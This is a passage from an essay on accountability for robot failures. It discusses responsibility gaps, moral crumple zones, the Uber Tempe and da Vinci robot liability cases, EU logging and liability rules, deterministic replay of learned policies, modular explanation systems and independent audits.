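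A memorised feature could still be a useful clue. If a feature tied to a particular training run was strongly active before an accident, the policy may have been repeating movements from that run in a room where they didn't fit. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor that warns users when this happens. But an investigator would have to weaken the feature in a replay to find out whether it affected the outcome.

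### Repair without a located fault

Ko argues for finding the faulty component partly because retraining is costly and uncertain. But retraining sometimes works well enough. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) examines a compressed policy that moved an object in 90 per cent of attempts but never carried it to its destination. When the researchers retrained it with added recordings of successful runs by the original policy it was meant to imitate, it succeeded in 18 of 36 new attempts, about the same as the original's 17 of 36. A version retrained without these recordings did not recover.

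The researchers could conclude that the fault lay in what the policy had learned and that the added recordings repaired it. They could not identify what in the recordings made the difference, and they inferred the fault from the robot's behaviour without measuring it inside the network. This may be an acceptable result for a safety investigation, but a better success rate on new attempts doesn't prove that a particular accident would now turn out differently. Investigators should therefore also run the repaired policy on the recorded accident, as Uber did with its newer software after the Tempe crash.

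## Who answers for a failure that cannot be explained

A hospital may be content once its retrained delivery cart stops hitting people. The injured patient may also want somebody to pay for her treatment, admit a mistake, or tell her why the cart hit her. People use "responsible" to mean at least four different things, so if nobody can explain the cart's decision, what she can get depends on which of them she is asking for.

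### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose investigators know that the cart's learned policy received a sharp image of the patient and drove on at full speed, but they can't find out why.

| Meaning | Question | Does the answer require an explanation of the cart's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What made a difference to the injury? | Only if the cause has to be something inside the network |
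| Blame | Does anybody deserve criticism or punishment? | Usually not, because it depends on what people knew and did |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay? | It depends on what the law requires the patient to prove |
| Answerability | Who owes the patient reasons, and can they give them? | Yes for "why did it drive on?", no for "why did you buy it?" |

Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. The patient would not have been hurt if the cart had stopped, or if the hospital had never bought it, so the failure to stop and the purchase both pass the counterfactual test. The responsibility scores that Ko assigns to components of a network are also causal in this sense.

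Legal liability varies most. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability for products, she has to show that the cart was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

People are answerable for what they did when they can give reasons for it, owe those reasons to others, and have to respond to objections. After a failure, people expect an account of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make it harder to determine who is responsible. The cart can't answer for itself, so the patient has to ask people. A hospital manager who doesn't know why the cart drove on can still say what tests she asked for, whether there had been near misses, and why she allowed onto a ward a machine that nobody could fully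 explain.

A manager may avoid answering for a robot's failure. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to answerability in computing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists them as the problem of many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. None of these depends on a neural network. Even if researchers could interpret every learned policy, the manager could still blame the supplier, and the supplier could still point to its terms of sale.

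### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for some robot failures comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot sufficiently control or predict what those machines will do.
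3. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

Matthias supports the first premise with ordinary examples. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible because he knew what a candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, a manufacturer passes control of a machine to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do.

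Sometimes nobody is responsible for a failure. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks the technician had too little control for us to hold him responsible, and that society bears the cost of such accidents.

He supports the second premise by describing how programmers gradually lose control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line, but a neural network has no such lines, so the programmer can only test how it behaves. A machine that keeps learning after delivery may also change its behaviour in response to people its maker never meets. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make some errors to improve.

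One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves battery power, starts to gallop, and runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the child's parents only switched it on. Matthias thinks society can either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

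The robot can't fill the gap by taking the blame itself, since punishing it would neither hurt it nor teach it anything.

### Objections to the argument

The second premise is true if it means nobody can predict each action, but blame for taking a risk seldom requires such a prediction. We blame a drunk driver because he knew that driving drunk could hurt someone, even if he didn't know whom he would hit or where. Sony's engineers might not predict galloping, but they would know that a robot dog moves around homes with small children in them. They could limit its speed or make it softer.

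Matthias argues that a statistical prediction, such as that 97 per cent of lifts will perform almost optimally, doesn't help with responsibility, since it doesn't guarantee against errors. This seems too hasty, because a company that knows its carts will hit about one patient a year can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which patient. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. People have much more control over their choices to build, sell, test and monitor these machines than over a machine's next movement.

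A defender of the gap can reply that some people will do all of this well. Suppose the cart's developer tested it thoroughly, the hospital followed the instructions, somebody watched for near misses, and the cart still hit a patient. Blaming any of them would be unfair. I think this reply is right, but it leaves a much smaller gap, and one that looks less peculiar to learning machines. Matthias accepts that nobody was to blame for the vehicle in the sandstorm, and doesn't regard this as a threat to morality. If learning machines become common and often fail despite everyone's best efforts, the difference would be the number of such accidents.

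Matthias's argument is also weaker for a robot that doesn't learn after delivery. If a cart's policy stays the same between updates, the cart can't learn new behavior on the ward, and its developer can test the exact version that the hospital will use. The developer can do this even without being able to interpret the policy.

Whether investigators can explain a failure afterwards is separate from whether anyone could have foreseen it. They might fully explain the galloping and still find that no reasonable engineer would have expected it. Or they might never learn why a cart drove on, but find that its developer had skipped the tests. The developer is then the obvious person to criticise, although without an explanation it is harder to show that the skipped tests would have revealed this particular fault.

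Philosophers have since argued that the gap Matthias described contains several different gaps. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame. There is a moral accountability gap if the people involved can't understand or explain what they and their machine did, and a public accountability gap if citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that act on their behalf. There is an active responsibility gap, before any failure, if the people who design and use a machine don't see preventing harm as their job.

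These gaps need different remedies. A better log might help the hospital explain itself, but it can't make someone who took every reasonable precaution culpable. Convicting an engineer might satisfy the public's wish for punishment but still leave the patient not knowing why the cart hit her.

### Fault as a failure to test and educate

If control over testing is what matters, the law could look for fault there. This is roughly what two roboticists and a law professor propose. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, accept that developers can't make a complex robot fully predictable. But developers can control how much they test it and how clearly they describe its limits to procurers, who put together a system for a particular use, and to end users. Smart and his co-authors identify four kinds of failure:

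- In a syntactic failure, the robot misidentifies something, and the developer hasn't told the procurer that it might. A detector for people in red shirts may really find red, person-shaped blobs, including a white shirt under a red light.
- In a semantic failure, the software doesn't do what people meant. A human guard who is told to patrol a warehouse knows not to leave the building to question somebody he sees through the window. A robot needs to have this spelled out.
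- In a testing failure, nobody tested a condition that mattered. A security robot tested only on moonless Friday nights may fail to detect people under a full moon.
- In a warning failure, nobody told users about a danger they could have avoided.

Suppose the hospital cart stops for patients in white gowns but not green ones. Investigators can ask whether the developer tested it with different gowns, whether the hospital told the developer what its patients wear, and whether anybody passed on the results. They can find the answers in test records, contracts and emails without knowing why the network responds to the colour.

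Hindsight is a problem for this approach, because after any accident somebody can name the test that would have caught it. Smart and colleagues say developers usually weigh the cost of a test against how likely the condition is. That works fairly well for their example from South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Sleeping on floor mats is common there, so a developer selling to that market could have foreseen this. It works less well if a cart fails only for green gowns under one kind of lamp beside a mirrored lift door. Smart and colleagues call their theory a provocation and say researchers still have to work out which tests matter most. They also think strict liability may be the better approach in some contexts.

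Companies might also misuse warnings to shift fault onto users. Smart and colleagues do think that fault shifts towards users who ignore a clear warning and take a robot somewhere its developer hasn't tested it, but they count a warning only if people can reasonably follow it. People are very bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that has been driving itself. If a company can't make that handover safe, Smart and colleagues say it has to design around the problem or start the design again.

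### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, in which pilots do more monitoring than flying. The design of the controls also kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing with them.

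The official French report named several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

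Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer and its software. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault. If she is right, slow explanations are bad for operators, because the person at the controls is the only visible cause until someone finds out what the software did.

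### The prosecution of the Uber operator

Elish predicted that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a reasonable test of her idea, because she published her article before prosecutors had charged anyone in the case. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she didn't rule out charges against the operator.

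In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further reasons. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

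Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone, rather than watching the television show playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

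The case fits Elish's idea in some ways. Vasquez was the nearest human and the only person a criminal court punished. Uber had relied on one person to stay alert, which people do badly when a machine is driving. The law journal raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

But Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots, who were trying to understand a confusing emergency. She had a working brake and steering wheel, but she was looking down. She also did not shield Uber completely, since the company settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona. The court does not seem to have misattributed the blame to her. The better complaint is that no one else was held criminally responsible, and that the prosecutor who cleared Uber never publicly explained why.

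The NTSB explained Uber's software and the company's safety failings in detail, yet Vasquez was still the only defendant. An unreadable control policy had little to do with this outcome. Explaining a failure evidently doesn't guarantee that everyone who contributed to it will be held responsible.

### Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital

A missing explanation can do more direct harm in a claim for compensation. On 9 June 2005, surgeons in Pennsylvania began removing Roland Mracek's cancerous prostate with a da Vinci surgical robot, made by Intuitive Surgical. Partway through, the robot began displaying error messages. *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, the trial judge's opinion (Kelly, 2009), describes how the team restarted the robot several times, telephoned technical support and moved one of its arms out of the way. A company representative came to the operating room but couldn't fix it either.

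After a gap of about 45 minutes, the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. A week later, Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding. He was left with erectile dysfunction and pain, and he sued.

According to the opinions, nobody disputed that the robot had stopped working in the middle of an operation. But Mracek submitted no expert report on what was wrong with it, arguing that a jury could see that a machine that displays errors and shuts down is defective. Judge Kelly disagreed. Earlier courts had let jurors decide without an expert whether a chicken-cutting machine needed a blade guard, but not whether a truck's bumper was defective, and a surgical robot was more complex than a bumper. The surgeon's report described the errors but not their cause, and for all the judge knew, the same robot had worked perfectly in dozens of other operations.

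Pennsylvania law offers a way around this, called the malfunction theory. A claimant who can't identify the defect may ask the jury to infer one if he shows that:

- the product malfunctioned;
- nobody was using it abnormally;
- there was no other reasonable explanation for the malfunction.

Kelly found that Mracek had done nothing to rule out other explanations. A failure analysis would have helped him do so. An engineer with the robot's error log might have been able to tell whether the fault lay in an arm, the software or how the team had set up the robot. Neither court opinion mentions such a log.

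Mracek also had no evidence that the robot's failure had caused his injuries, a problem the judge considered even more serious. Erectile dysfunction is a known risk of the operation, and his surgeon had chosen the robot to reduce that risk. No doctor had written that he would have been fine if the robot had kept working.

The appeal court rejected Mracek's case mainly for this reason. Barry (2010), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, wrote that a claimant can rely on circumstantial evidence but still needs some evidence for each part of the claim. So even a perfect explanation of the error messages would not have been enough. Mracek needed an expert on the robot and probably a medical expert as well.

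The same appeal court has since shown more confidence in juries. The opinion by Bibas (2025), in a case about a pistol, begins, "Do not underestimate jurors." According to Marshall Dennehey's *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc., 148 F.3d 132 (3d Cir. 2025)*, the court held that a claimant needs an expert only if the jury would otherwise have to speculate. Mracek might still have lost under this rule. The court's example of a case that may still need an expert was a van that suddenly catches fire for no obvious reason, and a robot that suddenly stops is similar. The claimant in the pistol case also had experts on the defect itself.

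### The EU's new rules of proof

The European Union has changed the rules for people in roughly Mracek's position. Its new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, covers software as well as physical products. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold before then stays under the older rules. Several of its provisions deal with failures that a claimant can't explain:

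- If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
- The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
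- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complexity, and the claimant can show that she faces excessive difficulties without explaining how the AI system works.

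This could make a large difference to the patient whom the cart hit. If the manufacturer withholds the log, the court presumes a defect. If the log shows a clear image of her and a command to drive on, she has a good argument that the cart obviously malfunctioned, and she doesn't have to explain the decision. The manufacturer may have to explain it to rebut the presumption, which will be difficult with a policy that nobody can read. The opacity therefore largely disadvantages the company that chose to sell the policy.

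Under these rules, Mracek would probably have done better at proving a defect, since error messages and a shutdown look like an obvious malfunction. He might still have failed to prove that the defect caused his injuries. They can follow a prostate operation in which every machine works, so a court might not consider them a typical result of a robot shutting down.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. A company that sells learned policies will presumably try this defence. A claimant who wins gets money but may not learn why the cart drove on, because the manufacturer might well prefer to pay her rather than find out, or admit, the cause.

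### Duties to record and report

A right to see evidence is worth little if nobody kept any. Two other EU laws require some records, and Britain has its own scheme for self-driving vehicles. These were the main duties and dates as of October 2026:

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
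| EU Machinery Regulation | Certain self-evolving machines must record data on safety-related decisions, kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years. | 20 January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | People must give inspectors the information they require about incidents. | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Most high-risk robots would probably fall under the rules for products, and so have the later date. Road vehicles have separate EU legislation, so the Act's logging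 duties don't apply directly to self-driving cars.

A lesser-known rule in the AI Act could be particularly useful to investigators. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a developer who tries to fix a cart overnight could destroy the only version of the system that would repeat the failure.

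The records may still be gone when a claimant needs them. Under the Product Liability Directive, she generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the AI Act lets a company delete its logs after six months. If it deletes them before she complains, a court may find it hard to treat the missing logs as a refusal to disclose.

The Machinery Regulation requires records so that manufacturers can show the authorities that a machine meets the safety requirements, but it gives an injured worker no right to see them. The duty to record decisions also covers only software that performs a safety function, so if a cart has a separate emergency stop, its manufacturer could argue that the duty doesn't apply to the policy that steers it. It is also debatable whether a policy that finished learning before delivery is "self-evolving".

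These laws mostly address data that companies would otherwise withhold or not record. None of them requires a company to record why a learned policy chose an action.

Britain has also made liability depend less on explaining the failure. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, without the victim having to identify a defect, and can then claim against the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also protects the person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle from prosecution for how it drives itself, as long as they respond properly to any request to take over. This should prevent some moral crumple zones, but it would not have helped Vasquez, whose job was to supervise a test car.

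### Protected inquiries and a victim's right to evidence

The protection that encourages witnesses to talk to safety investigators can also prevent an injured person from using their evidence. Winfield and colleagues write that information from major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims against organisations. If the same rule covered everything a robot investigation collected, investigators could find out why a cart hit a patient, but she could not use any of that evidence in a legal claim.

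Aviation law is less absolute than this. The 2010 EU regulation that Winfield and colleagues cite lets the competent authority release protected records if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits, but the NTSB's rules let the parties use its investigators' separate factual reports.

This distinction between facts and statements suits robots quite well. A nurse may stop talking if a lawyer can read her interview to a jury, but a wheel-speed sensor records the same numbers whoever reads them. So there is good reason to protect the nurse's interview, and much less to keep the cart's log from the patient.

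But a manufacturer is more like the nurse. If it regularly loses lawsuits because of its logs, it may decide to log less, which the draft standard for robot recorders would allow. Giving victims access to logs will work only if the law also specifies what a robot must record. Privacy also limits what the patient should see, because the cart's camera has recorded other patients.

An engineer's explanation of the log is a harder case. Uber's staff gave the NTSB such explanations after the Tempe crash. If claimants' lawyers could freely obtain them, engineers would probably be more careful about what they said, and investigators might learn less. If the explanations stay protected, a victim may receive thousands of rows of numbers and have to pay an expert to interpret them, the kind of help Mracek lacked.

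The EU's rule that courts may demand understandable evidence partly solves this problem. The engineer can speak frankly to the safety investigators under protection, and the court can separately require the company to explain its log. The company might give the court a more flattering version, but the patient's own expert could check it against the same log and ask for the policy to be run again.

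## Designing robots that can be investigated

Courts and investigators can use only the evidence that a robot's designers arranged for it to keep. Most of the obstacles in the earlier cases point to a fairly specific design requirement:

| Obstacle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The data look the same whatever the cause | Sensors that respond to the likely causes, such as force sensors in a gripping robot's wrist |
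| Clocks disagree | One clock for all components, or regular entries giving the difference between clocks |
| An update has replaced the software | An archive of every version, and a log entry naming the one in use |
| The policy makes random choices | A record of the random numbers it used |
| Somebody could edit the log | A cryptographic seal that an outsider can check |
| Only the manufacturer can read the log | An open format, and a key that investigators can get from somebody else |

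Designers can check the first requirement before they sell any robots. They can produce failures with known causes, as Pathak and Krishna did, and add a sensor if different causes produce recordings that look the same.

A robot can seal its log by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each record together with the previous record's fingerprint. Anyone who changes an old record then has to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change. A manufacturer with full control of the robot could do that, so the robot should also send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an insurer, every few minutes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the log contains, but it won't match a log that somebody has rewritten. The seal can't show that a sensor was accurate or that the software recorded everything it should have.

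If a robot's log is encrypted, investigators who have the robot may still need the manufacturer to unlock the log. Designers could give one key to the owner and deposit another with a safety body. Investigators also need a copy of the robot's control policy that they can run, which companies will be much less willing to share than a log.

### Storing a network's activity

The fullest record of a learned policy would include the network's internal activity at every step, which methods such as MIND need. An illustrative calculation shows why designers might not store it. Suppose one layer produces 4,096 numbers at each of 256 positions, each number takes two bytes, and the policy runs ten times a second:

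256 × 4,096 × 2 bytes × 10 per second ≈ 21 MB per second, or 75 GB per hour

Thirty such layers would fill more than 2 TB an hour. The policy's input is far smaller. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, needs

224 × 224 × 3 bytes × 10 per second ≈ 1.5 MB per second, or 5.4 GB per hour

The images therefore take about a fourteenth of the space of a single layer. An investigator who has the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own body and the exact policy can recompute any layer later. Designers can save more space with lossless compression. Ordinary JPEG compression changes the pixel values, so if the policy originally received the uncompressed image, recomputing from the JPEG might give a slightly different result.

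A robot could also keep the last minute of one layer's activity, about 1.3 GB, in temporary memory and save it after a collision or an emergency stop. Investigators could then compare a sample of the original activity with what they recompute. They need a check like this because stored inputs alone aren't enough if replaying them doesn't reproduce the original computation.

### What can spoil an exact replay

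The order of events inside a robot can vary between runs, which can make faults hard to reproduce. Many robots run on ROS 2, a software framework whose components send each other messages without waiting for one another. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that finds objects in camera images and a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detection. If the detector takes slightly longer than usual, the planner works from image 2 instead of image 3. If image 2 leads to a bad command, the fault may disappear when somebody repeats the test with the same images. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on Autoware.Auto, self-driving software in which messages could arrive in a dangerous order.

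A complete set of camera images wouldn't tell an investigator which image the planner had used. The log has to record that separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Retriever*, present a framework for building robot software that makes these choices explicit. In one of their examples, a component runs at 0.50 seconds, after the values 1, 4 and 9 have arrived at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35 seconds. It receives 9 if its rule is to take the latest value, and both 4 and 9 if its rule is to take everything from the last 0.30 seconds. For an exact replay, Zhao and colleagues would log:

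- the time of each step;
- the particular inputs it used;
- timing decisions, such as whether the robot skipped a step when it fell behind;
- the random seeds, or the outputs of any component that behaves randomly.

They prove that, with these records and otherwise deterministic components, the order in which the computer runs the components no longer affects the result. They tested this by repeating a simulation of a bouncing ball 100 times and got identical traces, but they didn't reconstruct a robot accident.

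Huang and colleagues instead propose fixing the order in advance. Each component reads its inputs when it is activated and releases its output after a set delay, even if it finishes early. In their example, a detection that starts at 30 milliseconds always comes out at 55. The drawback is that fast results have to wait. *RSLCPP* (2026) offers a library for repeatable ROS 2 simulations that usually needs no changes to a robot's source code. Some existing software is harder to adapt, though. Teper and colleagues can't convert applications in which several components send messages on the same channel, because the receiver can't tell which component sent each message.

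Many learned policies also start from a sample of random noise and refine it into a sequence of movements, as *vla.cpp* (2026) describes, so the same image and instruction can produce different behaviour. Storing the noise takes little space and is safer than storing the seed, the number that starts the random generator. A seed reproduces the noise only if the generator is the same and has already produced the same number of values.

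The rounding differences that Du and Chen avoided by using an idle server also arise between different types of graphics processor, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). When two outputs are nearly tied, these differences can determine which one the model produces. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that 2.5 to 8 per cent of the codes its models assigned for robot camera frames differed between two types of processor. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that Nvidia doesn't promise identical results across processor designs for its standard library of neural-network routines.

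Cooper and colleagues report that repeated runs on a single device usually match. A manufacturer could therefore avoid much of the problem by keeping a working example of each type of on-board computer it has sold. According to *DiFR* (2025), an investigator can rerun the policy and check for an exact match if the model, software and device are fixed and the routines don't depend on how many requests the computer handles at once.

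Even then, the software may have an input that nobody thought to record. One language model that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made up to 37.6 per cent of the results appear to diverge between processors. A household robot with the date in its prompt could behave differently in every replay until somebody noticed that the date was the cause.

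Simulators have faults of their own. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found several in the standard test suites for VLAs. In one suite, the position of the clutter depended on how many trials had already run, even with the same seed. Another didn't specify which version of its physics simulator to use, so an update could alter the images. In a third error, the robot and objects returned to their saved positions, but the program that judged success still used targets from a different scene. An investigator using such a simulator might conclude without good reason that a repair had worked or failed.

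Rerunning a policy on the real robot is a poor way to investigate a failure. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that one trained policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on a real arm, but in only 2 of 10 from the same starting positions six days later. Random sampling, a change in the light or a change in the arm may each explain some of the drop, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

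Designers can log the commands the policy outputs at every step, which takes almost no space and lets investigators check a later recomputation. If the recomputed commands match the logged ones throughout, the recomputed internal activity is probably close to the original. A stored fingerprint of one layer's activity would show whether that layer matches exactly. If neither the commands nor the fingerprint matches, investigators know they are studying a different computation from the one that preceded the accident.

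### Modular robots and end-to-end policies

Even a perfect replay doesn't show how an opaque policy chose the robot's actions. Designers can divide the software into modules that produce intermediate results people can read. Zhao and colleagues built a two-armed robot this way and had it search four closed drawers for a spice and season some food. One module stores beliefs, such as whether the top-left drawer contains the spice (yes, no or unknown). A vision-language model plans up to five steps ahead, and a monitor determines when to start the next one. The vision-language-action model π0.5 turns the current step into movements.

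Suppose a robot that logs its beliefs and plans keeps opening the wrong drawer. If the log shows a false belief, investigators should look at the camera or the memory. If the belief is right but the plan is wrong, they should look at the planner. If both are right, the fault lies in the movements. An end-to-end policy, which goes straight from images to movements, has no such intermediate steps to check unless its developers add some.

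The modular robot also performed better than π0.5 alone. It achieved 73 per cent of the possible progress on the spice task, compared with 0 per cent for π0.5, and 100 per cent on a task that involved taking objects out of a bag, compared with 41 per cent. This is weak evidence for modular design in general, because π0.5 alone had no record of which drawers it had searched. When Zhao and colleagues removed the memory from their own system, it searched the first drawer over and over, and progress on the spice task fell to 20 per cent.

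Zhao and colleagues thought that most of the remaining trouble came from the low-level policy, which makes investigation harder because it is the only module whose decisions nobody can read. The policy receives camera images as well as a command, so it may do something other than what the command specifies, like the arm that took the cream cheese when its plan was to pick up the soup. The planner was an external service, so an investigator might be unable to obtain the same version later and would have to rely on its logged outputs.

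Dividing the software into modules can cause failures, as when Uber's software discarded Herzberg's past positions each time her label changed. An end-to-end policy has no such labels to mishandle. But the investigators could find Uber's mistake and describe it in a sentence, and engineers could correct it without retraining anything.

### HEXAR

A modular robot's logs can be long, and most users can't read them. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, tested a way of turning them into short answers. They gave each of a robot's five modules its own "component explainer":

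| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, with a list of example failures to guide it |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed template reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
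| Pizza recommender | A method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the recommendation |

When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether a step failed or the plan was invalid. If so, it calls the explainer for the module where the problem occurred. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

Love and colleagues ran the system on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, in a studio apartment. They created 20 situations by changing settings, placing obstacles or inserting bad plans. In one, the robot couldn't drive because it was still on its charger. In another, a person refused to help it. They recorded three versions of each situation and asked three questions about each recording, 180 in total, such as "What happened?" and "Why didn't you bring it?"

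They compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One ran all five explainers and had a language model combine the answers. The other gave all the logs to a single language model.

| Result | HEXAR | All five explainers | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Identified the cause with no false statement | 93% | 67% | 66% |
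| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. Consulting the other explainers as well mostly added errors. For the robot on its charger, HEXAR gave only the correct reason, while the combined version also reported a nonexistent fault in the plan.

Three of the co-authors judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they disagreed on only about 1 per cent, so the ratings are probably sound. However, the 180 answers cover only 20 situations, and all the systems used the same fairly small language model. A stronger model might do better with the full logs.

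The 97 per cent figure applies to known faults in a robot whose modules already report a lot about themselves. The speech explainer can report a timeout but not a broken loudspeaker, because timeouts are the only failures its designers defined for it. The navigation explainer had examples of the failures it might encounter. Investigators of a real accident often have to find a cause that nobody listed in advance, such as disinfectant on a sensor.

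A learned policy would also deprive the selector of its best clue, which in HEXAR is the status that marks a step as failed. A hospital cart that drives into a patient at full speed may register no failure until the impact, and its policy may have no separate step to mark as failed. The only learned decision-maker tested in this way was the pizza recommender, a small decision tree, and its one situation involved no malfunction. Ranking a few ingredients is far easier than explaining a steering command computed from 150,000 pixel values.

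Love and colleagues call the single language model their "end-to-end" baseline, but it explained the same modular robot from the same logs. The 24-point difference in root causes is therefore not a comparison between modular robots and robots that run end-to-end policies.

### Independent audits and company secrets

A company may build all of this into its robots and still refuse to let outsiders examine the policy, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes auditors as intermediaries. The group included Winfield, Jirotka and a former chairman of the NTSB. The auditors would check whether a company had assessed the risks beforehand, kept an audit trail for analysing failures, and followed the rules of the places where its system operates. Like financial auditors, they would see confidential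 material without publishing it.

The same arrangement could solve part of the replay problem. An auditor could hold a sealed copy of every software version and the computer it runs on. Investigators would request particular replays and receive all the results, while the policy stayed with the auditor. Falco and colleagues don't propose this, but it would keep the company from choosing which replays to disclose.

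Falco and colleagues expect insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce the audits. An insurer could refuse to cover robots that lack recorders, for example, because it needs to know who caused an accident. They also imagine a garage that knocks a self-driving car's sensors out of alignment while repairing a flat tyre. The car's own log might contain only bad readings, so the audit trail also has to show who worked on the car and when.

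A familiar weakness of audits is that the auditor may want to please the company. Falco and colleagues suggest licences that dishonest auditors could lose, and fines large enough to outweigh a bribe. Audits also need rules that can be checked with a yes or no, and a company could satisfy a rule requiring a recorder by installing one that stores almost nothing. The rules would have to list the data the recorder must store, and Falco and colleagues leave that list to each industry.

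In Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), Falco argues that even a robot lawnmower should have a recorder. The article reports that the group wants companies to publish recorder data and information from interviews so that other manufacturers can learn from them. The paper specifies that the data should be anonymous. Disclosure seems right for counts and descriptions of near misses, but publishing interviews would discourage witnesses from talking, and a video of somebody's kitchen is hard to make anonymous.

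### Privacy and speed

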